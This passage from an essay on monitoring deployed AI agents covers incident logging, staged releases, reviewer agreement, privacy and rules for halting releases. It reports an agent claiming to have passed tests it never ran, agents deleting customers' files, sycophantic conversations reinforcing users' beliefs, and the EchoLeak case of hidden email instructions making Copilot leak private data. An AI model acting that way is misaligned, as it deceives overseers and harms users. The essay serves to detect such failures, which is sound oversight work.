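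Ezell and colleagues recommend leaving private information out of the initial report but keeping fuller logs for investigators who ask. Those logs may be deleted before anyone asks for them. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, kept nothing for some approved customers. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer discovers a corrupted backup after 90, nobody can reconstruct what happened. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage when an agent has access to something risky, such as a user's bank account.

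EchoLeak, their main case from 2025, shows how little outsiders can learn without such records. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices describe what the attack could do but not why it worked. Copilot may have treated the attacker's instructions as the user's, or its safeguards may have failed to filter the email. Without the logs and a record of Microsoft's changes, outsiders can't judge whether the fix would stop a similar attack.

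An investigation can't show how common a failure is, and a thorough one can be expensive, as METR's six days and $400,000 at OpenAI suggest. But once investigators know the cause, they can search the logs for other sessions with the same conditions. If outdated instruction files led to the folder's deletion, the company can find every session in which the agent read one.

### Following users over time

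Some harms never appear as a failure in any single session. A programmer may be pleased with every answer an agent gives her, but after a year be unable to fix her own code when the agent is offline. Rao and colleagues list the effort required for long-term tracking as one of the main obstacles to monitoring.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that could gradually weaken a person's hold on their own beliefs and decisions. In some, Claude supported a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm, so a company that monitored only satisfaction scores would have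 mistaken them for successes.

These figures measure potential harm, because conversation records don't show what happened to people afterwards. To learn that, researchers have to ask the same people more than once. Anthropic says in its privacy terms for interviews conducted by Claude that it may combine participants' answers with summaries of their Claude use, and compare the answers of people who take part repeatedly. This could link what people do with how they say it affects them, although volunteers may differ from other users.

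People who drop out can distort the result even more. Suppose the company surveys 500 programmers, then asks them a year later whether they have lost skills. Of the 300 who reply, 30 say yes, or 10%. If 60 of the 200 who didn't reply would also have said yes, the true figure is 18%. The company should try especially hard to reach people who have stopped using the agent. It should also survey similar programmers who don't use the agent for comparison, since people's skills can decline for other reasons.

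### Releasing a new version to some users first

When a company gives everyone a new version at once, it can only compare failures before and after. METR's study of Claude Code did this over a period that spanned the release of a new model. The method is simple, but a launch can attract new users and lead existing ones to try harder tasks, which can also change the number of failures. A company can avoid this problem with a *comparison group*, by randomly assigning some users to the new version and an equal number to the old one. News coverage, holidays and changes in demand then affect both groups alike.

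Suppose the coding agent's new version handles 50,000 sessions and the old version handles another 50,000 in the same week. The monitor flags 500 of the old version's sessions and 600 of the new one's. If flags were equally likely in both groups, a gap at least this large would occur about 0.3% of the time. But a monitor can make different mistakes with a new model, so staff should read random samples of flagged and unflagged sessions from both groups before concluding that the new version behaves worse.

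The company should assign each customer, rather than each session, to one version. Otherwise, the old version may have to repair code that the new version broke, and the failure would count against the old version. The company should also compare important kinds of session separately, since an overall average can hide a problem like Claude Code's memory bug.

A trial of this size can't reliably detect rare failures. If the old version corrupts a database once in 50,000 sessions and the new one does so twice as often, the new one still has a 14% chance of corrupting none during the trial. A week is also too short to reveal slow harms. The company could keep a small group on the old version for several months, but those customers would have to wait for any improvements.

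### Is reading too subjective, expensive and intrusive?

Reviewers do disagree about what counts as a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) had a newer language model recheck 993 real coding sessions that an earlier model had marked as failures, and the two disagreed about 255 of them. People and models also disagree. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing an AI judge's labels. The researcher and the judge agreed 83% to 94% of the time on three of the categories, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57 to 0.64.

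Such disagreements can change an audit's results substantially. If a second reader rejected one of the two unflagged failures in the coding agent's first sample, the estimate would fall from 990 to 495. Two people should read every apparent failure among the unflagged sessions, along with some of the sessions that seemed fine, and the company should publish both estimates if they can't agree. Automated counts also depend on judgment, because somebody had to decide what the monitor looks for, and readers of a dashboard seldom see that decision.

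Cost is a serious objection for small companies. Reading the first sample of 3,000 sessions would take about 500 hours, and participants in the NIST workshops said some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. An airline with 10,000 chatbot conversations a month could reasonably read only 300 of them. For a company whose coding agent runs a million sessions a week and can delete a customer's files in any of them, a few full-time readers are a modest expense.

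Privacy is harder to resolve, because reading random sessions means reading the work of people who did nothing to prompt a review. Clustering reduces the intrusion. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of Anthropic's 2026 studies and failed. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that protections of this kind can leak sensitive details, and they dispute that the Imperial test rules this out. *Urania* (2025) offers a mathematical privacy guarantee by reporting only keywords that many conversations share, but this leaves analysts with less detail. Companies could also ask some customers for permission to read their sessions, though the sample would be less representative.

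Nobody can compare one reader's notes from March with another's from June, but a company can count the failures the notes describe. Suppose several readers notice that the agent claims to have passed tests it never ran. Staff can turn this into a question: of the sessions in a given week where the agent reports a test result, in how many did it not run the test? They then write a definition with examples, have two people label a few hundred sessions, and measure how accurately a monitor applies the definition. For this failure they may not need a language model, since a simple program can compare the agent's claim with its record of commands.

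The same step would have helped with the coffee brand's ordering agent, whose automated judge repeatedly recorded cart problems but had no category for them. Anthropic similarly recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to explore what each category contains. Staff still have to read random sessions regularly, because a new version of the agent may fail in ways the existing categories don't cover.

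### When a warning can stop a release

Finding a problem achieves little if nobody has to respond. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is when monitoring detects an anomaly. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but no rule required the company to act on them when the numbers were favourable.

A company can write such a rule before it sees any results. For example, if at least two of five expert testers independently describe the same problem and attach examples, the release stops until someone outside the product team has investigated. A named executive can overrule the stop only in writing, with reasons the testers can read.

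Requiring two testers is a compromise. Suppose each tester has a 10% chance of raising a mistaken concern about a harmless release and a 50% chance of noticing a real problem:

| Rule | Harmless releases stopped | Releases with a real problem stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One tester is enough | 41% | 97% |
| Two testers must agree | 8% or less | 81% |

These figures assume that the testers work independently. If they have similar backgrounds or discuss the model with each other, they are more likely to miss the same problems and raise the same false alarms. The company might also let a single tester stop a release when the possible harm is severe and hard to undo.

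The rule also has to specify what evidence would end the pause. Suppose the outside investigator looks for the problem in 200 new conversations and finds no sign of it. By the rule of three, the problem could still affect up to 1.5% of conversations. A company might accept that for an irritating tone, but not for an agent that deletes customers' files.
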